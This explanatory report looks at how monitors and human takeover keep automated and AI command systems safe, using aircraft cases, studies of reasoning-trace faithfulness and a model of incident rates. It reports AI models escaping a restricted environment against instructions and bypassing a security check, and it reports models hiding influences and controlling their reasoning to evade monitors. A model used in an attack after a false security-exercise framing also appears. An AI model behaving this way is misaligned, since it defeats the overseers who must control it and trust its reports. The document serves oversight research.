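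The safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup are running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that in the original design, a fault in the operating system could crash either one and leave the vehicle unprotected. The guarantee also depends on engineers knowing what the backup can recover from, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats as the main constraint on safe switching. This is much harder to know for an AI command system, because engineers can use physics to calculate whether a car can stop before a wall but have no equation for whether a commander can still undo an order that has reached four units and a software agent.

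### An F-16 that pulls itself up

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his F-16 rolled into a dive. It fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed "two recover" three times. He had no other way to intervene, and the student could not hear him. During the third call, the jet rolled upright and climbed by itself.

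The US Air Force had begun installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, less than two years earlier. The system uses data on the aircraft's position and performance, along with a digital map of the terrain. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if it immediately began its escape manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. When that path, plus a safety buffer, touches the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre. This is the simulated form of Simplex, with the pilot as the complex controller.

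The system acts only when the last chance to pull up is about to pass, because fighter pilots sometimes dive on purpose. Waiting that long gives pilots who are awake time to pull up themselves. Suppose pilots make 1,000 steep dives at a practice range. In 999 of them, the pilot pulls up 3 seconds before the last possible moment, and in the other, the pilot has passed out. A system that acted 5 seconds before the last moment would interrupt all 1,000 dives to save one pilot. A system that acted 1 second before would save the same pilot and interrupt only that dive.

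The designers chose when the automatic recovery should start by experiment. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated their anxiety and the timing. The researchers measured how much time remained before a recovery would only just have scraped the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

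The requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Ranking collision prevention last may have saved more aircraft by making pilots less likely to turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to do so.

Several rules limit needless activations. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the jet is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre to work, or when its own checks find a fault in equipment it relies on. A faulty navigation unit, for example, could otherwise make it roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, reported that engineers had kept adjusting the predictions and altitude buffers after 2010 to reduce needless activations further.

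The pilot keeps authority over the system and can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, switch the system off, or choose a mode for low flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection. According to Shapiro's Air Force magazine article *Point of Recovery*, the system prompts the pilot to act before it takes over and gives back control once the jet is on a safe path. Every fighter pilot has trained to fly the recovery manoeuvre, so a pilot who regains consciousness halfway through can tell what the aircraft is doing.

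In this case the machine takes control from the human, the reverse of a takeover from an AI command system. The method carries over because the monitor works the same way whether a human or a machine is flying. Pilots accepted the reversal because the machine takes over for a few seconds, to do one thing, in a situation where nobody wants the alternative. Those conditions may be harder to reproduce.

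Shapiro reports that test flights ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If real flights resemble the tests, that record gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one fly-up in 550 fails. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in service since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither figure is recent.

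The individual cases are persuasive because a cockpit recording can show whether the pilot was responding, but a count of saves does not show how much safer the fleet became. Pete Mapes, the Air Force physician whose review revived the programme after 2003, found an earlier accident study unusable because it left out the hours flown. The count of saves also leaves them out, and Lockheed Martin does not compare it with the number of needless activations or of crashes that the system failed to prevent.

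### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX also had software, called MCAS, that could move the controls without the pilot's approval. It contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The MAX's engines are larger than the older 737's and mounted higher and further forward, which made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as near a stall. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It was not a safety monitor in the Simplex sense.

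The trigger for MCAS was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. In the version Boeing first delivered, a high reading from one sensor was enough to make MCAS push the nose down during manual flight with the flaps up. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

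*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, describes what the flight recorders captured, based on preliminary reports from Indonesia and Ethiopia. On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right from the start. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. Later, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command, but only partly for the last few.

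Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) found that several of these movements together could leave the nose too heavy for the pilots to hold up with the column. Boeing had classed an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond immediately.

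Recognising it was harder than Boeing had assumed. The false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. So one broken sensor looked like several problems, each with its own checklist. Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses reproduced only the stabiliser's movement and, according to the NTSB, left out the sensor failure and the alerts that came with it. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, which quotes the Indonesian investigators, reports that Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, and that the Lion Air crew took longer. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), the investigators also found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction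 of the software.

A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight and landed safely. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again. This showed him which system was at fault, but the next crew did not benefit from what he had learned. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists nine contributing factors from the Indonesian report, including that the aircraft's log did not mention the continuous stick shaker or the checklist the earlier crew had used.

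The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew about the cutout switches, since the FAA had issued an emergency directive after the first crash. They appear to have used them after the second nose-down command. That stopped MCAS, but it left the aircraft out of trim and very hard to fly, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

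### What Boeing changed

The modified software compares both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5°. Aviation Today (2020) reports that if the disagreement lasts for a specified time, the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, switches off for the rest of the flight. MCAS now acts only once for each high reading and stops while the pilots still have enough control of the aircraft. The alert for sensor disagreement now works on all the aircraft, whereas before it worked only on those whose airlines had bought an optional display.

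| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first delivered | MCAS after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to act | A predicted escape path that touches the terrain | A high reading from one sensor | High readings from two sensors that agree |
| Response to a faulty input | Stays inactive if it detects the fault | Could act on the false reading | Switches off if the sensors disagree |
| Repetition | Ends when the path is clear | Every time the pilot stopped trimming | Once per high reading |
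| Total effect | One short manoeuvre | Could build up beyond the pilots' control | Leaves enough control to fly with the column |

When two sensors disagree, the system can tell that one of them is wrong, but not which. That is enough here because MCAS can safely be switched off. Without it, the MAX handles differently only in conditions that airline flights rarely enter. If an aircraft needed a system like MCAS to stay in the air, engineers would have to add a third sensor or some other way to find the faulty one.

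The FAA also required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. To meet this requirement, Boeing added a monitor that compares the aircraft's two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands. The FAA had approved the original design, so it has an interest in showing that the repair works, though regulators from other countries examined the same data. The principle is sound for command systems too, because designers should assume that some operators won't respond correctly within three seconds of an unfamiliar fault.

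The NTSB recommended testing pilots with every alert that a failure would produce, and developing systems that tell them which action to take first. A test of an AI command system could copy this by feeding the system a false track and letting all the consequences reach the operator, including phone calls, instead of presenting only the bad order with a label on it.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

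Suppose a command system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 10 are faulty. A monitor detects 90% of the faulty decisions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. It will catch 9 faults and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real.

Because the faults are so rare, a 1% false-alarm rate still produces eleven false alarms for every real one. If an operator spends five minutes investigating each alarm, the work takes about nine hours, eight of them spent on false alarms. Ignoring every alarm would be the right call 92% of the time, which gives operators a strong incentive to stop looking. The same arithmetic applies whether the alarm comes from a sensor, a run of recent errors or a worrying line in a language model's reasoning trace.

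It applies even more to monitors that check constantly. If Auto GCAS made ten independent checks a second and each had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the jet would pull up needlessly about once every 28 flying hours. Successive checks are not independent, since each uses nearly the same data as the last, but the example shows roughly how accurate such a monitor has to be.

One remedy is to act only when two checks agree. This changes the results considerably if the second check is as good as the first and its errors are independent.

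| Rule | Faults caught (of 10) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Both checks must agree | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Either check is enough | 9.9 | 199 | 5% |

Requiring agreement removes 99% of the false alarms but raises the share of faults missed from 10% to 19%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors. A door that reopens for nobody wastes a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms in order never to miss a person. But a fighter that pulls up unnecessarily during an attack may ruin the mission.

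An organisation can also combine the two rules, so that either check can pause a decision but only both together can cancel it. With the numbers above, this would cause 209 pauses in 10,000 decisions. At ten seconds each, the pauses would total 35 minutes, which is tolerable for supply convoys but probably too much for a Patriot battery under missile attack.

These results depend on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second check also fires on just 10% of the first one's false alarms, joint false alarms rise from 1 to 10, and the share of joint alarms that are real drops from 89% to 45%. If it fires on half of those false alarms, the share is 14%. If the two checks always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing and the share returns to 8%.

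The two Patriot batteries that both misidentified the F/A-18 may have been wrong for the same reason. The MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors are on opposite sides of the aircraft, and on the accident flights only the left one gave a false reading. But the Lion Air jet's faulty sensor had left a repair shop miscalibrated. If one shop had repaired both sensors in the same way, both might have given the same false angle. In an AI command system, having a second language model check the first is weak protection if both use the same intelligence report. A flight plan from air traffic control would be a better second check on a radar track, even if it was sometimes out of date, because an error in the plan is unlikely to have the same cause as an error in the radar.

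### The West Point gate

In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, proposes something like a Simplex monitor for military AI. He points out that the US Defense Department requires that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but nothing in the software ensures that they do so before a fast system has acted.

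His answer is a layer that sits outside the AI system and treats it as a black box. When the AI proposes an action, the layer checks whether the AI has the authority to take it, then allows the action, hands the decision to a human, holds, or aborts. Moving a drone or collecting more sensor data might proceed without human approval. A strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. Before any high-stakes action, the layer would hold for a limited time and abort if no approval came. It would also send more decisions to a human when trust in the system's inputs fell, or when the proposed action did not match the system's own assessment.

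The best argument for placing the check outside the model comes from a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers presented the task to a model as an authorised security exercise, and the model carried out most of the work of breaking into about 30 organisations. A restriction inside the model can fail in this way because attackers can influence the model through the messages they send it. An outside layer that checks for a signed order avoids this problem because it does not respond to conversation. Oktenli suggests anchoring the layer in hardware that the AI does not control, which would also help with the crashes that can disable a Simplex monitor.

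Aborting by default is the right choice for a strike that can wait, but not for an air defence battery facing a missile. It also lets an enemy keep the weapon from firing just by jamming its link to the commander. A commander might reasonably accept that risk for a drone that hunts vehicles, but not for the defence of a crowded base.

The article is an opinion piece and reports no tests of the layer. It gives no thresholds or error rates, so nobody can yet apply the calculation above to the proposal. The layer could also overload operators. Oktenli writes of agents that make hundreds of small decisions a minute. If an agent makes 300 and the layer refers 1% of them to a person, that person gets three a minute, or 20 seconds for each. That is hardly enough time to examine a target before clicking "approve".

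It is also unclear how the layer would identify a target and its surroundings. It can request approval for a strike near a hospital only if it has information that the hospital is there. If that information comes from the AI's own description of the target, the AI's mistakes carry over to the layer, however well its hardware resists attack. A gate on the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would have received a request to fire at an incoming missile, with little time left. Checking the request against the system's own assessment would have found no conflict, because the request was based on that same wrong assessment.

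Oktenli also rightly warns that a control which checks steps one at a time will miss harm that comes from a series of steps that each look permissible. His design does not really solve this problem. Setting the level of authority by the target catches a dangerous last step, but it would miss an agent that does its damage through fifty low-stakes steps, such as moving supplies away from a unit one truck at a time. To catch that, the layer would have to keep a running total or predict where the sequence leads, and the article does not explain how it would do either.

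The most important difference from Simplex is that the gate has no backup controller. When Auto GCAS intervenes, it flies the aircraft to safety. The gate can refuse an action, but an aborted cyber operation may leave a network half changed, and a drone refused permission to strike still needs a course to fly. The "hand to a human" outcome works only if that person already understands the situation, and the gate does nothing to prepare them.

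Parts of the idea could come close to what Simplex offers. A simple program can verify that a weapon is inside an agreed area, that an order carries a valid signature, that the authorised time has not expired, or that the system has stayed within its missile allotment. Engineers could test those limits thoroughly, and they would hold regardless of the AI's assessment. But an outside layer can tell a missile from a returning fighter only if it has independent evidence.

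The history of Auto GCAS suggests a way to test the rest. The gate could run for some months during exercises, recording what it would have done but unable to block anything. Testers could plant known faults, including slow sequences and false but consistent target data. They could then count the faults it caught and the good actions it would have interrupted, and measure how much time remained when it referred a decision. They could also ask commanders when they would have wanted it to step in, as the researchers asked pilots diving at the ground in 1995.

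## Reading the reasoning of language-model agents

A gate outside an AI command system needs independent evidence to recognise a wrong order. If the system is a language model, then unlike Patriot it also writes an explanation of each order and, in many models, pages of reasoning. Developers already search this text for signs of misbehaviour, but experiments since 2025 suggest that operators should be careful about treating it as a record of why the model acted as it did.

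### One order, four windows

In an invented case, a supply officer supervises a language-model assistant that reads reports and dispatches trucks. Two camps need fuel, but there is only one convoy. At 07:55 the assistant orders the convoy to North Camp, explaining that this morning's stock reports show North with less fuel. The trucks leave at 08:05, so the officer has ten minutes to stop them.

The assistant read yesterday's reports and a message from a colonel who thought North should come first, but it never opened this morning's reports. South Camp used most of its fuel overnight and will run out by noon. The officer could look for the mistake in four places.

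| Window | What it holds for this order | Speed | Can the officer use it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "This morning's reports show North with the least fuel" | Seconds | Easy to read, but gives no sign that it is false |
| Reasoning trace | Perhaps a line about the colonel's message, perhaps nothing | Minutes to read | Only partly |
| Internal activations (the numbers the model computes between input and output) | A pattern that a trained detector might link to deference | A fraction of a second, once someone has built the detector | No |
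| Action log | Yesterday's reports opened 07:52, colonel's message 07:53, order sent 07:55 | Seconds, if the screen shows it beside the explanation | Yes, if it is in plain words |

Comparing the explanation with the log is the fastest way to catch this mistake, because the explanation cites reports that the assistant never opened. An ordinary program could make the same comparison for every order, provided that the software running the assistant's tools keeps the log and the model cannot edit it. But a log shows only what the assistant opened, not what it relied on. If the assistant had opened this morning's reports and followed the colonel anyway, the comparison would have found no discrepancy.

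### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

Researchers test faithfulness by changing an input and checking whether the stated reasoning mentions it. For the fuel convoy, a tester would run the assistant with the colonel's message and again without it. If the convoy goes to North with the message and to South without it, the message influenced the order. If the trace then discusses only fuel levels, it is unfaithful. Over many such pairs,

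faithfulness rate = influenced runs whose reasoning acknowledges the input ÷ all influenced runs.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied this test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the answer in the hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace included an acknowledgment that the answer depended on the hint. The share of traces with an acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and varied with the type of hint.

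| Hint | Influenced runs that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata includes an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from a database without permission | 79.4% |

(Young left the sixth hint, a reordering of the options, out of this comparison because it influenced few answers.)

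The colonel's message most resembles the professor's opinion. If a trace doesn't acknowledge the message, that is only weak evidence that the message didn't decide the order. Suppose the officer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it did. At an acknowledgement rate of 53.9%, a trace that doesn't acknowledge the message lowers that probability only to about 32%, even if traces never acknowledge an influence that wasn't there.

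These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's other method counted a trace as faithful if it contained certain keywords, and sent the rest to a panel of three models. It gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint. A trace that reads "the colonel prefers North, but let me check the fuel levels" would pass the keyword test and could fail the stricter one. Even a passing mention is useful to an officer, though, because it identifies something to check.

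The wording of the hints also affects how often models acknowledge them. In a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which Young's study extends, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit. Nobody could use either study's figure to predict how often an assistant in a supply office would report that a colonel had swayed it. Choosing a larger model would not reliably make its reports more faithful, because Young found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness.

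Young also describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. If a command assistant behaved similarly, the officer might not discover how much the assistant relied on the colonel's advice when that advice was good.

The final answer can also omit influences that appear in the trace. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces in Young's study mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and no answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but some of it may have arisen because the prompt required the models to select one answer and did not require them to justify it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted reasons in the trace itself. One planted line was an instruction to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific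 groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, such lines affected the models' answers without the models disclosing it. An officer who sees only the model's explanation may therefore miss an influence that is visible in the trace.

### What people get out of a trace

In Young's study, the median trace for one multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a trace of that length would take about 3 to 12 minutes to read, and the officer has ten minutes for the whole decision.

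Even a patient reader may misjudge which parts of a trace influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested 80 people with university degrees on traces from two models solving school maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model continue from there, to find which earlier sentences changed a later one. Participants then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

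This test is harder than the officer's task. In the paper's sample question, the influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and removing it changes what the model writes next. A reader could reasonably dismiss that sentence and still notice that a trace never mentions this morning's stock. The result is a good reason to distrust a reader's account of how a model reached its answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether people can spot a missing fact.

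People are also less careful when they agree with the model. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's answer were less likely to notice errors in its reasoning, and those who missed the errors still reported high trust. An officer who already expected the fuel to go to North would be less likely to catch the mistake.

Giving people the underlying evidence appears more promising. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which only some participants saw an explanation with the model's verdict. The explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites earlier research that people check a model's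 answer only when checking is easy enough. For the convoy, a link that opens this morning's report at the line for each camp would probably help more than the full trace.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Because people read slowly, developers use a second model to read the traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several competing laboratories, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. A monitor can be useful even when a trace is unfaithful, as long as the trace contains enough clues. If the assistant wrote "no need to open the new reports" and never mentioned the colonel, its trace would be incomplete, but a monitor could still flag the order.

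A case from 2026 shows why a monitor also needs to follow a whole series of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it was told to post the results of one task only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task used a public benchmark whose instructions said to post results to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. Earlier models had given up at that point.

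In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and got past a security check that had blocked it. It had explained that it was trying to get around the check, both in its comments to the user and in its trace. OpenAI reports that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself. Controls that judged single actions apparently did not use the model's plain-language explanations.

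OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model had done. It also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

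OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that all the ones they missed were low-severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

OpenAI did not publish counts of caught actions, missed actions or false alarms, although it acknowledged that it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. The model also did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. One of the missed "low-severity" actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out and did nothing. The operator of an AI command system would want to treat a missed dangerous order as serious even if the order failed only because of a bad connection.

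The user also decides whether to resume, and Mitchell and colleagues warned that users usually want the job finished. A command post could give that decision to someone else, but this would cause a delay.

OpenAI's monitor might not have caught the fuel order, because the assistant broke no instruction. The supply office could add a rule that the assistant must open the day's reports before sending fuel. Skipping this step would then be a violation, and a few lines of ordinary code could hold the order until the assistant had opened the reports.

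### A drop in monitorability

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performed a task, and Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. Sol saw either Astra's reasoning trace, its actions and outputs, or all of these.

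Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its trace and from the full record, but easier to monitor from its actions alone. Some of the improvement in monitoring from actions was real, because Astra's final answers disclosed certain influences more often. In another test, however, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation. Monitors that could read the trace still did much better than those that saw only actions.

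OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter traces, some of them nearly empty. Astra can also do much more without writing out any reasoning. The system card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks it can manage this way may now be about ten times longer. This is a particular problem for short decisions with large consequences. Choosing between two camps takes little reasoning, so a capable model might send the convoy to the wrong one and leave almost no trace to inspect.

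In two of the tests, longer traces did not close the gap. Astra's answers shifted when a piece of information was added, but its trace gave an apparently unrelated reason, much as an assistant might follow the colonel while writing about fuel levels. In one of those tests, on health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often than Sol's did. Many of Young's models had done the opposite, mentioning the hint in the trace but not in the answer. Software that looks for undisclosed influences should therefore check both the trace and the answer.

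Models can sometimes evade this kind of monitoring. OpenAI also measured how well they can follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing it all in lower case. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In an earlier article, OpenAI considered this ability unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time.

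OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but flags would also fall if the model misbehaved just as often and the monitor detected less of it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found low rates of misbehaviour but did not consider them strong evidence either way, partly because Astra often wrote that it might be in a test.

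Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's "looped" architecture, which lets a model reuse its internal layers to do more computation before it writes anything, also alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning was completely hidden. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its traces, but it does not yet know what did.

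In the meantime, OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company and pages people who can stop the work. It has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model is behaving as intended, but it has not published that limit.

### How oversight could erode

The UK AI Security Institute had warned of such losses in May 2026. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded from interviews with 25 experts and a literature review that current oversight depends on properties of today's models that are likely to disappear unless developers act. They identified more than twenty ways this could happen.

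Today's agents mostly store notes and exchange messages as text. Taylor (2026), summarizing the report, describes future systems that might store memories as lists of numbers or keep changing their own weights between sessions. Suppose the colonel had given his opinion last week and the assistant had stored it as a list of numbers. This morning's log would show no message from him, and the officer would be unable to read the stored opinion.

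The report's likelihood ratings for each change are expert judgements, not measurements. Astra's shorter traces fit the report's warning, but one model from one company cannot confirm a general trend. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts were divided on whether hidden reasoning would replace written reasoning, and on whether watching and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm.

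In a command system, whether a monitor needs to see the model's reasoning depends on the order. An order to fire on a hospital is alarming whatever the model's reasons, so a monitor can act on it without a reasoning trace. An order sending fuel to the wrong camp looks like ordinary work, so a monitor that sees only actions could miss it. Taylor's summary likewise describes action monitoring as a minimum for oversight that is insufficient by itself.

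### What internal activations can offer an operator

If models write down less of their reasoning, their internal activations become more important. The simplest way to use them is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight, adds up the results and flags the case if the total passes a threshold. To build one for the supply office, engineers could run thousands of past orders with and without messages from senior officers. They would record the activations each time and fit the weights to separate the orders that a message had changed from those it had not. The faithfulness test would provide these training examples.

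According to Taylor's summary, developers have started using simple probes in some products. More advanced methods are still experimental aids for auditing models before release and are not mature enough for wide use where safety depends on them. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as one of several alternatives, but the monitor it uses for Astra in deployment reads text and actions.

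A probe that works in a study shows that the activations contain information about the colonel's influence. An officer could use it only if engineers had also measured its false alarms on ordinary orders, where such influence may be rare, and checked it again after each update to the model. The officer would also need a clearer display than a score of 0.83. It might read "The colonel's message may have decided this order" and show this morning's stock figures underneath. The supply office might not be able to build such a probe if it rents the model from a company that does not share its activations.

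### Asking the questions before the system is in service

Designers have to decide what the officer will see long before the first convoy leaves. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to find problems at the design stage. The assistant described in the abstract is for command and control, but the one in the worked example is a hypothetical AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The example draws on a 2023 incident in which an overloaded controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency.

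In this method, analysts draw two loops side by side, one for the person and one for the machine, each of which observes, makes sense of the situation, decides and acts. Wherever information passes between the loops, analysts ask how the transfer could fail and trace the consequences. In the example, a controller who cannot understand a recommendation in time may start ignoring the system or accept its advice without understanding it.

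The paper's six questions about the machine's output also work for the fuel convoy.

| Property | Question for the supply office |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often does the assistant choose the camp that needs fuel more? |
| Bias | Does it favour camps whose officers send more messages? |
| Variability | Does it choose the same camp if it gets the same reports five times? |
| Stability | Does a 1% change in South's stock send the convoy the other way? |
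| Uncertainty | Does it tell the officer that a stock figure is a day old? |
| Robustness | What does it do if one camp sends no report? |

Stability matters because the assistant works faster than the officer and could change its order while the officer is still checking the previous one. One remedy is to replace an order only when the new choice is clearly better, for example when the other camp has at least three hours less fuel.

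Larwood and colleagues ran no experiment, so it is unknown whether teams that use the method build safer systems. Their six questions also don't cover whether an assistant's stated reason is its real one. An assistant could choose the right camp nearly every time, give stable and well-qualified advice, and still offer explanations that had nothing to do with its choices. Larwood and colleagues invite others to add questions, and the faithfulness test would be an obvious addition.

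The officer could run a version of that test during the ten minutes by having the software repeat the decision without the colonel's message. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so one changed answer might be chance. If the assistant chose North in nine of ten runs with the message and two of ten without it, the officer would have good reason to hold the convoy and open this morning's reports.

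## A mathematical model of when to take over and when to hand back

The officer in the fuel example had to judge one order, but someone who supervises an AI system all day also has to decide when a run of mistakes justifies taking over its work and when it is safe to give the work back (a handback). *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats these two decisions as one optimisation problem.

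The model has two ways of running a project. In human-directed operation, a person chooses the actions, with suggestions from the AI, and decides how much effort to spend checking its work. In autonomous operation, the AI chooses the actions, with only a small automatic safeguard. Human work has a higher cost than the AI's, checking adds to that cost, and every switch between modes has its own cost. The best policy maximizes progress plus the final quality of the work over a fixed period, minus these costs and a penalty for instability.

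### How one error raises the risk of another

The model counts two kinds of error. A state incident occurs when the AI forms, reports or passes on a false belief about the project or its surroundings. An action incident occurs when the AI proposes, attempts or reports an action that it is unable or not allowed to take. In one recorded session, a coding agent caused an action incident when it tried to read a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it caused a state incident when it reported that a setup step was missing from code it had already inspected, although the code contained the step. In the fuel example, mistaking yesterday's stock for today's would be a state incident, and sending the trucks over a bridge closed to them would be an action incident.

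One incident can lead to another because the agent goes on working from the false belief or the failed action. Yan and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

rate of incidents now = baseline rate + what each past incident still adds

In symbols, with i for the type of incident being predicted and j for the type that has already happened,

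λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ Σₖ φᵢⱼ(t − tⱼₖ)

Here λᵢ(t) is the current rate of type i incidents, μᵢ is their baseline rate, and tⱼₖ is the time of the kth past incident of type j. The function φᵢⱼ gives the amount that incident still adds to λᵢ(t), and this amount shrinks over time. Each pair of types has its own function, so a false belief can raise the rate of bad actions as well as the rate of false beliefs.

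In an invented example with one type of incident, the baseline rate is 0.02 incidents a minute, or one every 50 minutes. Each incident adds 0.06 to the rate, and that addition decays with a time constant of 10 minutes, so about 37% of it is left after 10 minutes. The operator takes over when the rate reaches 0.10 and hands back control when it falls to 0.04.

| Minute | Event | Incidents per minute |
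|---|---|---|
| 0 | First incident | 0.080 |
| 5 | Just before the second incident | 0.056 |
| 5 | Second incident, and the operator takes over | 0.116 |
| 10 | No further incident | 0.078 |
| 15 | No further incident | 0.055 |
| 21 | The operator hands back | 0.040 |

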